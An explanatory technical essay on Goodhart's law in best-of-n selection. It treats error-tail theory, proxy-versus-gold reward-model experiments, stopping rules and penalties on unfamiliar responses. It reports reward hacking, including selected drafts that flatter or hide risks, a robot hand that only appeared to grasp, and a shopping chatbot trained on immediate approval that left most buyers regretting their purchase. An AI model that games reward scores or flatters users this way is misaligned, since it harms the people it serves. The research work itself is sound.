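In a normal distribution, values get much rarer with each step away from the average. Fewer than 1% of draws that are at least four standard deviations above average reach five. An extreme rating is therefore far more likely to come from moderate benefit plus moderate error than from an extreme amount of either. At ρ = 0.8, the most likely combination is 64% benefit and 36% error, however high the rating is. Both parts keep growing as selection gets stricter, so the user keeps gaining.

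If the probability densities of benefit and error both fall only as fast as e^(−√x), a rating of 100 made up of 50 points of each has a density proportional to e^(−14.1). If all 100 points come from one of them, the density is proportional to e^(−10), which is about 60 times higher. An extreme rating then reflects almost pure benefit or almost pure error, and nearly always error if errors have the heavier tail. The exponential distribution, whose density falls as e^(−x), is the boundary between this pattern and the one in which benefit and error both contribute substantially.

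### Normal, exponential and power-law errors

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes several error distributions, assuming that error is independent of benefit. In two of its cases, benefit is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a random draft averages 0.5. The table shows the average benefit of the top-rated drafts under three kinds of error, each with ρ = 0.9. The figures are calculated from the model, and the power-law errors have a density that falls as x^(−3.5), as in one of the paper's examples.

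| Share of drafts kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

With exponential errors, benefit reaches a plateau. Once the bar is above 1, no draft can clear it on benefit alone. Raising the bar further then cuts the number of good drafts and the number of bad drafts that clear it by the same factor, because an exponential error that has already passed one level is as likely as ever to go a given distance beyond it. The mix of good and bad drafts stays the same. At ρ = 0.9 this is true of the top 14% of drafts, and at ρ = 0.7 of the top 28%. Within that group, ratings carry no information about benefit, and the top-rated of 1,000 drafts is no better on average than the top-rated of 100. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang's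 own constants for this case are wrong because they take the variance of benefit to be 1 instead of 1/12. The plateau doesn't depend on the mistake.)

Power-law errors are mostly small, so moderate selection works well. When selection is extreme, large errors largely determine which drafts are selected. In this example, errors of at least x exceed x by an average of two thirds of x, so drafts that need larger errors to be selected tend to exceed the minimum rating by more. Suppose the minimum is 2. A draft with a benefit of 0.9 needs an error of at least 1.1, and its rating averages 2.73 if it is selected. A draft with a benefit of 0.1 needs an error of at least 1.9, and its rating averages 3.27 if it is selected. Among the selected drafts, the worse ones tend to have higher ratings, so the correlation between rating and benefit is negative. In the worst case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang found,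 it is about −0.5.

As selection becomes stricter still, the average benefit falls back to 0.5, the average for a random draft. It can't fall lower if errors are independent of benefit, because a more beneficial draft is always at least as likely to score above the cutoff as a less beneficial one.

The distribution of benefit also matters. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang modeled both benefit and error with power laws, the outcome depended on which had the heavier tail. If benefit has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top-rated drafts approaches 1, as in the Cauchy simulation that a reader of Lewis's essay ran.

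### A rule for how strictly to select

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, that selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of benefit. It is about 48% at ρ = 0.9 (they give 49%) and 75% at ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.7 it is 102%, so by this rule any selection can be counterproductive. To select the top 1% safely, a developer would need a correlation of 0.99995.

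Best-of-n keeps one draft in n, so a developer who followed the rule at ρ = 0.9 would stop at two drafts. In the normal model, choosing from two drafts gains 0.51 standard deviations of benefit, while choosing from 100 gains 2.26. At ρ = 0.7, the developer would pick a draft at random and give up the 1.76 standard deviations that choosing from 100 would gain.

The rule is too strict even for the power-law errors that motivate it. In the table above, keeping 48% of drafts gives an average benefit of 0.75, keeping 10% gives 0.90, and keeping 1% still gives 0.78. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, where benefit and error both follow power laws, the rule would set the limit at one draft in 256, but they found that harm began only at about one in four million.

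Part of the trouble is that their analysis follows the correlation within the selected group, which is a different thing from the group's average benefit. The normal model at ρ = 0.8 shows how far the two can diverge:

| Drafts kept | Correlation among those kept | Their average benefit (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.48 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% | 0.38 | 2.13 |
| Top one in a million | 0.24 | 3.96 |

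The correlation fades because the ratings of the kept responses vary little, as they do among the winners of best-of-100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it approaches zero extremely slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√(2 ln(1/α)), where α is the fraction kept. They describe normal errors as a very weak case of Goodhart's law and give a milder limit for them of exp(−1/(2(ρ⁻² − 1))), or about 12% at ρ = 0.9. But average benefit keeps rising as α falls below that limit too.

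A low correlation among the top 1% means that ratings are a poor guide for choosing within that group, but using them to choose the group can still be useful. If errors follow a power law, the developer can therefore deliver a random draft from the 10 highest-rated of 100. In the power-law example, this gives an average benefit of about 0.90, compared with about 0.80 for the top-rated draft. If errors are normal and ρ = 0.8, choosing at random from the top 10 reduces the gain from 2.01 standard deviations to about 1.4.

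### When selection gains nothing in the limit

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state general conditions under which very strict selection is no better than none. As the bar rises, the average benefit of the drafts above it returns to that of a random draft if

- benefit and error are independent,
- benefit has a finite average,
- errors are *subexponential*, meaning that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as one error does, and
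- the tail of benefit is lighter than the tail of error by more than a factor of t^p for some p greater than 1, where t is the height of the bar.

The third condition states the one-sided route exactly. When the sum of two subexponential errors is large, it is almost always because one of them is large by itself, and it can be either one. Power laws and lognormal distributions both satisfy this condition.

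A second theorem shows that average benefit can instead rise without limit as the bar rises. This happens if errors are independent of benefit and have a tail that falls faster than any exponential, and if benefit has a finite average and no upper bound. Normal errors have such a tail. Exponential errors meet neither theorem's conditions.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if reward scores have a heavy tail and a finite average, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the original model arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by moving a small probability, c/t, onto responses that score above t. This raises the average score by about c, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. If benefit has a light tail, such a model is no more beneficial than the original. A KL penalty in training therefore can't rule out a model with excellent scores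 and no improvement, although training may not find one.

Capping the scores prevents this in training. In best-of-n, rescaling the scores doesn't change which draft is chosen if it preserves their order. A hard cap does, because all drafts above it tie and the system has to pick among them in some other way.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to the word "catastrophic" because the result is no worse than if the developer had not selected at all. The essay's reply was that the word echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses a skill completely. The objection is fair for best-of-n. Under these conditions, a developer who generates a million drafts wastes computation and overestimates the winner's quality, but the user is no worse off than with a random draft.

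To find out whether real rating errors have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. One scored 16,000 responses from the chat model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. When the same reward model scored random strings of text, the results were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but the ones they found scored only slightly higher than ordinary responses and were too improbable to pose this kind of threat. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, since a heavy tail in the errors would normally show up in the scores.

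Gao and colleagues had already measured true quality falling under strong selection, which independent light-tailed errors can't produce. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality.

### Errors that depend on benefit

Several commenters on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to the independence assumption. One pointed out that an expert's opinion of a proposal is usually a good guide to its quality, but not if the proposal contains extremely clever manipulation. The error then comes from the response itself and may accompany low benefit. In the job example, hiding the new firm's weaknesses makes a draft less beneficial and also leads users to overrate it.

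Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that benefit and error are independent. They found that when the two are jointly normal and benefit varies more than error, dependence changes the numbers but not the overall pattern. The correlation among top-rated drafts shrinks to zero while their average benefit rises without limit, a combination they call benign. Because benefit varies more than error, ρ is positive, and the gain from best-of-n is still ρ·m_n.

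They also report that a negative covariance between benefit and error raises the expected benefit of drafts above a given bar. This is true but could mislead a developer who generates a fixed number of drafts. Suppose benefit has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 0.5625. If the two are independent, ρ is 0.8, each extra point of rating predicts 0.64 points of benefit, and the gain from 100 drafts is 2.01. If their covariance is −0.3, meaning that raters are more generous to worse drafts, each extra point predicts 0.73 points of benefit. But ratings then vary less and ρ falls to 0.71, so the gain drops to 1.79.

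When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on benefit, choosing the highest-rated drafts can be far worse for the user than choosing at random. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, benefit averages 1 and can't go below 0, and less beneficial drafts tend to have larger errors. As the rating cutoff rises, the average benefit of the drafts above it falls towards 0. With one choice of constants, the top-rated one in 10,000 drafts have an average benefit of about 0.0001, compared with 1 for a random draft.

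Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that lighter-tailed errors make the decline faster. That holds when drafts are compared at the same bar, but fewer drafts clear that bar when the tail is lighter. If the developer keeps a fixed, very small fraction of drafts, the average benefit of the kept drafts is about equal to that fraction, whatever the tail exponent.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had shown earlier that the expected benefit of the top-rated drafts can fall without limit. In their worst case, rating errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of benefit, but their tail is heaviest for the worst drafts. A developer who checked only that ratings were unbiased and equally accurate for good and bad drafts would not notice the problem.

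Errors don't need heavy tails to make stronger selection harmful. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which benefit has a standard deviation of 1. Errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 for drafts within one standard deviation of average benefit, and all other drafts have no error. Ratings are therefore perfect for the best drafts. By numerical calculation, drafts rated 1.75 have an average benefit of about 0.9, while those rated 4 average only 0.3, because nearly all of them are ordinary drafts with large errors. If the excellent drafts had errors just as large, drafts rated 4 would average 0.8. (Kwa and colleagues state that the average approaches zero as the bar rises. In fact it eventually climbs back towards 1, the highest benefit at which errors occur.)

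El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what its user wants. The developer chose among 100,000 versions of the system using a test that underestimated how addictive the content was. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, produced a satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the version that was actually best. In the normal model, ρ = 0.8 would have achieved most of the possible gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't claim that this simple example is compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a correlation measured over all candidates may be a poor guide to the quality of the top one.

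### Separate scores for correct and incorrect answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models questions whose answers are either right or wrong, with separate distributions of reward scores for correct and incorrect responses. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one.

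Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect responses are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Going from one draft to two helps if a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time, which means that μ_c is greater than μ_w. With very many drafts, the means hardly matter, and the highest-rated draft almost certainly comes from the group whose scores vary more. Adding drafts therefore first helps and then hurts if correct responses score higher on average but vary less, and it first hurts and then helps if they score lower on average but vary more.

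To find the scale at which the change happens, Yano and colleagues set the two highest scores equal, using the √(2 ln n) approximation for the expected maximum:

μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n)

Moving the means to one side and the spreads to the other gives √(2 ln n) = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c). Squaring, halving and exponentiating then gives

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25 instead, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. Halving the difference in standard deviations quadruples the exponent, so a small error in estimating them can change n* greatly.

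This model can produce a severe decline even when the correlation between scores and correctness is 0.8. Suppose half of the responses are correct. Correct ones have a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance that the winner is correct, calculated numerically, changes as follows:

| Drafts | Chance that the winner is correct |
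|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 100 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 7% |

A response with a score of 3.5 has a 97% chance of being correct, but one with a score of 5 has only a 21% chance, because correct responses almost never score that high. With more drafts, the highest-rated one is more likely to have such a score.

For this example, the formula gives an n* of 90, well above the peak at around ten drafts and well below the point near 1,000 where correct and incorrect winners become equally common. The approximation overstates how high the top scores are and ignores the share of responses that are correct. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale for the crossover, not the exact best number of drafts.

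### Tests on real reward-model scores

Yano and colleagues tested the model on an existing collection with 10,000 responses to each problem. The collection covers 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with problems from mathematics and programming benchmarks. They scored the responses with six reward models and simulated best-of-n by repeatedly sampling from the responses.

They report average scores for the six reward models in three settings, each pairing a benchmark with a language model. Correct responses had a higher mean score in all 18 combinations, and incorrect ones had a larger variance in 16. About 71% of individual problems met both conditions for selection to help first and hurt later.

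Even when those conditions are met, harm may begin only at an impractically large number of drafts. One of the reward models, from the Allen Institute for AI, produced scores with very different spreads for correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, and putting its average scores into the formula gives an n* of about 18. On harder problems answered by an older language model, the two spreads were almost equal, and n* was far larger than any number of drafts a developer could generate.

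Accuracy over all problems rose even at very large n. With one 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, best-of-n was right 33.5% of the time with 32 drafts and 39.5% with 8,192. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the problems that the researchers classed as showing reward hacking. Because they selected these problems for reward hacking, the fall is weak evidence of how common reward hacking is, but it shows that average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some problems falls sharply.

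### Deciding when to stop

Because a developer doesn't know at answer time which responses are correct, Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that uses only the scores. After each new draft, the system fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the distribution with the higher mean as the correct responses. It stops if the distribution with the lower mean has the larger spread and the estimated n* is no greater than the number of drafts already generated. It never stops before 32 drafts, because the approximation is unreliable for small numbers.

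With the Allen Institute's reward model and a budget of 8,192 drafts, the rule raised accuracy from 5.7% to 11.6% on the hacking problems and from 34.3% to 35.0% on all problems, while using 32% less computation. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, it used 28% less computation and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. At smaller budgets, the rule often reduced overall accuracy slightly. Its main advantage in these tests was therefore that it saved computation.

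The rule can fail when incorrect responses have the higher mean score, which happened on 11% of the problems. In most of those cases, the rule doesn't trigger and the system behaves like ordinary best-of-n. On 1.4% of all problems, the rule did harm by stopping early and preventing a later recovery.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation becomes harmful, and that it plausibly works against the developer's intent by default. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. The theorems alone don't support the claim about the default, since they show that some kinds of error lead to good outcomes and others to bad ones. Yano and colleagues' tests also show that scores can sometimes give a useful warning.

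But those tests used problems with checkable answers, so the researchers could confirm that the higher-scoring group was usually the correct one. The scores for 100 drafts of job advice might also fall into two groups. If the higher-scoring group consisted of flattering drafts that left out the risks, the rule would treat them as the good ones.

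## Best-of-n experiments in which a known score stands in for benefit

To find out whether real rating errors make quality level off or fall, experimenters need to know the quality of thousands of responses to the same prompt. People can't judge that many, so the experimenters use a large reward model to score them and treat its score, which they call the *gold score*, as the true quality.

The gold model first compares pairs of responses, and the experimenters use the results to train a smaller reward model, the *proxy*. A language model then writes many responses to new prompts. From each set of n, the experimenters select the response with the highest proxy score and look up its gold score. The proxy score stands in for the rating, and the gold score stands in for benefit. Since every response has both scores, the experimenters can measure the gain, the forgone benefit and the disappointment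 directly.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues established the design for these experiments in 2022, using reward models built on OpenAI's GPT-3. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no rater noise.

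As n increased, the average proxy score of the chosen responses kept rising, while their average gold score rose at first and then fell. Responses chosen by larger proxies, or by proxies trained on more data, had higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. When a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the responses, selection raised the gold score less because the average response was already better, but the gold score still peaked at almost the same n.

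These are averages over many prompts, and the gold score for a single prompt can change erratically as the number of drafts grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy chose "A sponge" from ten drafts, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 drafts it chose an answer about a tornado full of debris, with a gold score of −0.34, and from 30,000 it chose one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The proxy scores of these three answers rose from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95.

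### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by its KL divergence. For best-of-n, this depends only on n, because the choice depends only on how the proxy ranks the responses. Let u be a response's proxy-score percentile, written as a fraction. A random response is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The winner's density at u is n·u^(n−1), by the same reasoning as for the expected maximum.

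The KL divergence is the winner's average value of the logarithm of this density, which is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the winner, ln u averages −1/n, which gives the formula used earlier:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is exact if no two responses tie. The table compares it with the expected maximum m_n from the normal model.

| Drafts (n) | KL | √KL | m_n | m_n/√KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.28 |
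| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.51 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 1.33 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 4.27 | 1.35 |

Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score, measured from that of a random response, closely followed

gold gain = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each proxy. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it by running best-of-n with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well.

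The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If, for illustration, α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 drafts, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000, 0.66 with 60,000 and zero with about 24 million. Under this formula, a developer who used several times the best n would lose little quality but would generate many useless drafts.

### Why the normal model gives a straight line

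The linear part of the formula follows from the last column of the table. In the normal model, the gold gain is ρ·m_n, where ρ is now the correlation between proxy and gold scores. Since m_n is always about 1.3 times √KL, the gain is close to 1.3ρ × d, a nearly straight line through the origin with α ≈ 1.3ρ and β = 0.

If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent normal error, the proxy score also rises almost linearly, but with a slope of about 1.3/ρ. At ρ = 0.8, the winner's proxy score rises by about 1.65 for each unit of d and its gold score by about 1.05. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the two slopes as the amount of *regressional Goodhart*, their term for the effect of regression to the mean on a selected response.

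That reading is reasonable but uncertain. Gao and colleagues had rescaled each proxy's scores to predict the gold model's preferences as well as possible on separate pairs. In the normal model, this rescaling already includes most of the shrinkage, as a line fitted to past outcomes does, so any remaining gap between the slopes may have another cause. The proxy scores also curved slightly downwards when plotted against d, whereas m_n curves slightly upwards. This suggests that very high proxy scores were rarer than in a normal distribution.

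The normal model can't explain the later fall in gold scores, because under it each extra point of proxy score raises the expected gold score by the same positive amount. Gao and colleagues prove that when gold scores are normal, this is also approximately true for independent errors of any shape, if they are small enough. So either the errors had a different distribution or something other than regression contributed to the fall.

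Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. The longest of ten drafts is probably still a sensible answer, but the longest of 10,000 may be far past the point where extra length helped.

Normal errors whose size depends on the gold score could also cause a fall, as in the earlier example from Kwa and colleagues. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that when gold scores are bounded and the spread of the errors is largest at a single gold score, the winner's average gold score approaches that value as n grows. If the proxy is least consistent about poor responses, very strict selection therefore does worse than choosing at random. The spread eventually matters more than a response's gold score because the logarithm of the chance of a very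 high proxy score depends on the square of that score divided by the error variance, while the gold score's contribution grows only in proportion to the proxy score.

### Peak gain and the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues varied the number of training comparisons but found no simple rule for its effect. Aouad and colleagues studied the question again in September 2026 with newer models. Their gold model was a version of Llama adapted by Nvidia, with 70 billion parameters. Their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They trained each size on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of responses to prompts that users had submitted to a chatbot comparison site.

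They then tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each n, they averaged the result over all possible sets of n responses from the same pool instead of generating new ones. They recorded each proxy's highest average gold gain across the values of n they tried.

This peak gain grew roughly linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a fitted line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method (best-of-n or an idealised form of reinforcement learning), the line in √(ln M) explained between about 95% and 99% of the variation.

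Preference data therefore has severe diminishing returns, much like extra drafts. Going from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons adds 0.38 to √(ln M), while going from 30,000 to 300,000 adds 0.34 and requires ten times as much new data.

The evidence for the square root is weaker than the high percentages suggest. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the root explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from the square-root fit. The two functions have almost the same shape over this range, and a straight line in one accounts for about 99.8% of the variation in the other at the ten values of M tested for that proxy. For the two larger proxies, the square root fit significantly better when the labels were noiseless.

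The winner's curse also makes the peak gains too high, because Aouad and colleagues used the same 128 prompts to choose the best n and to measure the gain at that n. The bias is probably small, because results for neighbouring values of n come from largely the same responses and move together.

Their theory gives a reason to expect the square root. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses and so rank them completely. For 300,000 comparisons, that is about 775 responses. Substituting √(2M) for n in the earlier approximation for the expected maximum, √(2 ln n), gives √(ln(2M)). The amount of data therefore limits how many responses the proxy can distinguish, however many drafts the system generates.

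This theory explains a plateau but not a decline. An ideal proxy would score each response at its expected gold value given the comparisons. It would give an average score to anything the data didn't cover, so extra drafts would stop helping but wouldn't hurt. A real proxy can give a very high score to an unfamiliar response, which makes a decline possible.

### Skewed gold scores and noisy labels

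Aouad and colleagues also checked whether gold scores are normally distributed for a single prompt. They picked four prompts without looking at the scores and plotted all 8,192 gold scores for each. None of the four distributions matched a bell curve well. All had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones, with skewness between −0.22 and −0.75, compared with zero for a normal distribution.

A short upper tail means the best responses stand out less than the normal model assumes. The most skewed case is a creative-writing prompt. By a standard approximation that corrects for skewness and tail weight, the score that only one response in 160 exceeds should be about 2.0 standard deviations above average for this prompt, compared with 2.5 under a normal distribution. The m_n values in the earlier tables may therefore overstate what even perfect ratings could achieve. Four prompts are too few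 to establish how common this is, and the plots show only gold scores, not the proxies' errors.

In another test, they made the labels noisy. The simulated annotator preferred the response with the higher gold score only with a probability that depended on the size of its lead, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Peak gain still grew with the amount of data, but √(ln M) fitted it less closely, explaining between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, ln M now fitted slightly better than √(ln M). Aouad and colleagues suspect that it takes more data for the noise to average out.

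Reversals were most likely where the two gold scores were close and the choice mattered least, so a reversal rate of one third is less harmful than it sounds. Noise that reverses clear cases as often as close ones should do more damage, and the next experiment uses noise of that kind.

### Drawing fewer drafts or choosing less strictly

If the gold score peaks at some n, a developer can simply stop there. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a way to find that point from a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores. They convert the proxy scores to percentiles and look for the n at which one more draft would leave the average gold score unchanged:

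∫ g(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

Here g(u) is the gold score at proxy percentile u. The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so raising n moves probability from drafts below that percentile to drafts above it. At n = 100 that percentile is close to the 99th, so generating more than 100 drafts helps only if the top 1% by proxy score have better gold scores than the drafts just below them.

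In one example, the gold score is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which is highest at about the 92nd percentile and zero at the top. On a scale where the best possible response scores 1, a random draft averages 0.19. The best-of-n average peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 drafts, then falls to 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

The search is easy if the curve has only one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that best-of-n curves always do, but as stated it is too general. It holds if the gold score changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises, and it can fail otherwise. Suppose the good drafts are those between the 60th and 90th percentiles by proxy score, plus the top 0.1%. The chance that the winner is good is 30% with one draft, 53% with four, about 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. This curve turns twice, so a developer who stopped at the first peak would miss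 the later recovery.

*Soft best-of-n* keeps n fixed but sometimes picks a draft with a lower proxy score. Each draft's chance of being picked is proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). With λ = 0 the choice is random, and with a very large λ it is ordinary best-of-n. If three drafts have proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2 and λ is 1, their chances are 9%, 24% and 67%. Khalaf and colleagues also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of drafts for each prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The developer then tunes only the average number of drafts.

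One experiment tested soft best-of-n on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The experimenters made the proxy match the gold score exactly except among the best summaries, whose order they reversed. They measured how often the selected summary clearly beat a random one. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen softening parameter λ improved this result by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n from around 50 drafts upwards. Since the proxy had no errors below the reversed region, the test shows only that softening can avoid a decline the experimenters had built in.

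In a second experiment, closer to practice, Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences of a gold model that was itself trained on human judgments. They used each dataset size with accurate labels and with 25% label noise, then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The gold score fell more with noisy labels and with less training data. Where it rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached about the same peak and stayed near it. In some runs the gold score fell from the first extra response, and picking at random was best. In a few it stayed flat or fell over a wide range of n, then suddenly rose.

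None of these methods reduces ordinary regression to the mean. In the normal model, drawing fewer drafts or softening the selection lowers the disappointment and the gain in the same proportion. For example, at ρ = 0.8, softening that lowers the winner's average rating from 2.5 standard deviations to 2.0 also lowers its average benefit from 2.0 to 1.6. Both methods therefore reduce benefit except where strict selection does harm.

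Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction for reinforcement learning. They place the effect of regression in the α term of their formula, and that term stays the same if developers periodically stop to collect fresh labels and train a new reward model. The formula does imply that this retraining makes the later decline smaller.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

If the decline comes from responses unlike the reward model's training data, a system could lower the scores of such responses. Yu and colleagues do this with a method they call *caution*. They train a second, smaller network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's error is larger on unusual text, so it indicates how unfamiliar a response is. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward score and selects the response with the highest result.

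They used correctness as the true measure of each answer, rather than a gold model's score. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning problems). They trained the second network on GSM8K alone. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
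|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward score and penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. Accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak in Yu and colleagues' table, although they describe it as rising steadily with n. On the two harder sets, the best method was to pick the most familiar response without using the reward score, because the reward model was so misleading there that using it at all made the choice worse.

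Unlike a smaller n, the penalty may also reduce ordinary regression, because it changes the order of the drafts. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and did not follow the required format. With the penalty, it fell to 996th place. If unfamiliarity tends to accompany rating error, subtracting the penalty makes the combined score a better guide to quality, which amounts to a higher ρ. In the simplified mathematical model from which Yu and colleagues derived the forgone benefit, the share by which the penalised choice falls short of the best response shrinks to zero as n grows, whereas for ordinary best-of-n it stays at 1 − ρ.

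The higher peak on GSM8K fits this account, since 82.6% is above the accuracy that selecting by the reward score achieved at any n. It doesn't prove the account, because the harm from unfamiliar responses may begin well before the peak and lower accuracy there. In that case, the penalty raised the peak by removing more of that harm.

When the second network learned to reproduce random features instead of the reward model's own, accuracy at 512 drafts never exceeded 74.9%. More powerful versions of the network reproduced the features better but were worse at detecting unusual responses. Penalizing unfamiliar responses can also count against good advice, because the one draft that raises an overlooked point about the notice period may be the least typical of the hundred.

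### What a gold score leaves out

The gold score is itself a model's estimate of quality. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", the usual solution. The experiment therefore counts selecting the pothole answer from 30,000 drafts as a recovery in quality.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They cite an earlier project in which human judges rewarded a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. An experiment that used those judges' preferences as the gold score would have counted the apparent grasp as a success.

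Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the gold score, the gold score has a correlation of 0.8 with benefit, and the errors in the two steps are unrelated. In the normal model, best-of-100 raises the gold score by 2.26 standard deviations, which is 90% of the possible gain, but raises benefit by only 1.81, or 72%. With a perfect proxy, the gold score would achieve 100% of its possible gain and benefit would achieve 80%. More preference data can't close the remaining gap in benefit, because the labels contain the gold model's errors.

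These experiments can reproduce rater noise by corrupting labels, as Aouad et al. and Khalaf et al. did, but they can't detect stable error that the gold model shares with the people whose judgments trained it. The remedies don't address this error either. Khalaf et al. suggest tuning n with scores from a language model acting as judge or from a more expensive reward model, which would fit n to whatever that model scores highly. A penalty on unfamiliar responses won't filter out flattery if the assistant's typical drafts are flattering. And if the gold model gives confident advice high scores, a proxy that picks overconfident drafts counts as accurate, so the gold score of its picks can keep rising with n while users do worse.

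## Studies that compare people's ratings with what they gained

To find errors that a gold model shares with human raters, researchers have to record both how people rate a response and how things turn out for them. A study bears directly on selection by rating if it has both measures for the same response and if ratings were used to select the responses or train the assistant. Most studies meet only one of these conditions or neither.

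### A shopping assistant trained on immediate approval

Liang and colleagues met both conditions in an experiment on 200 people, which followed their work with simulated shoppers. Participants did the same shopping task and rated the chatbot immediately afterwards. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

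In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used one version of the chatbot and ten used another. Both versions were Llama-3-8B trained on the preferences of a simulated shopper. For one version, the simulated shopper compared two conversations as soon as they ended. For the other, it saw a simulated outcome of its purchase before comparing them.

| Average result | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on approval after simulated outcomes |
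|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

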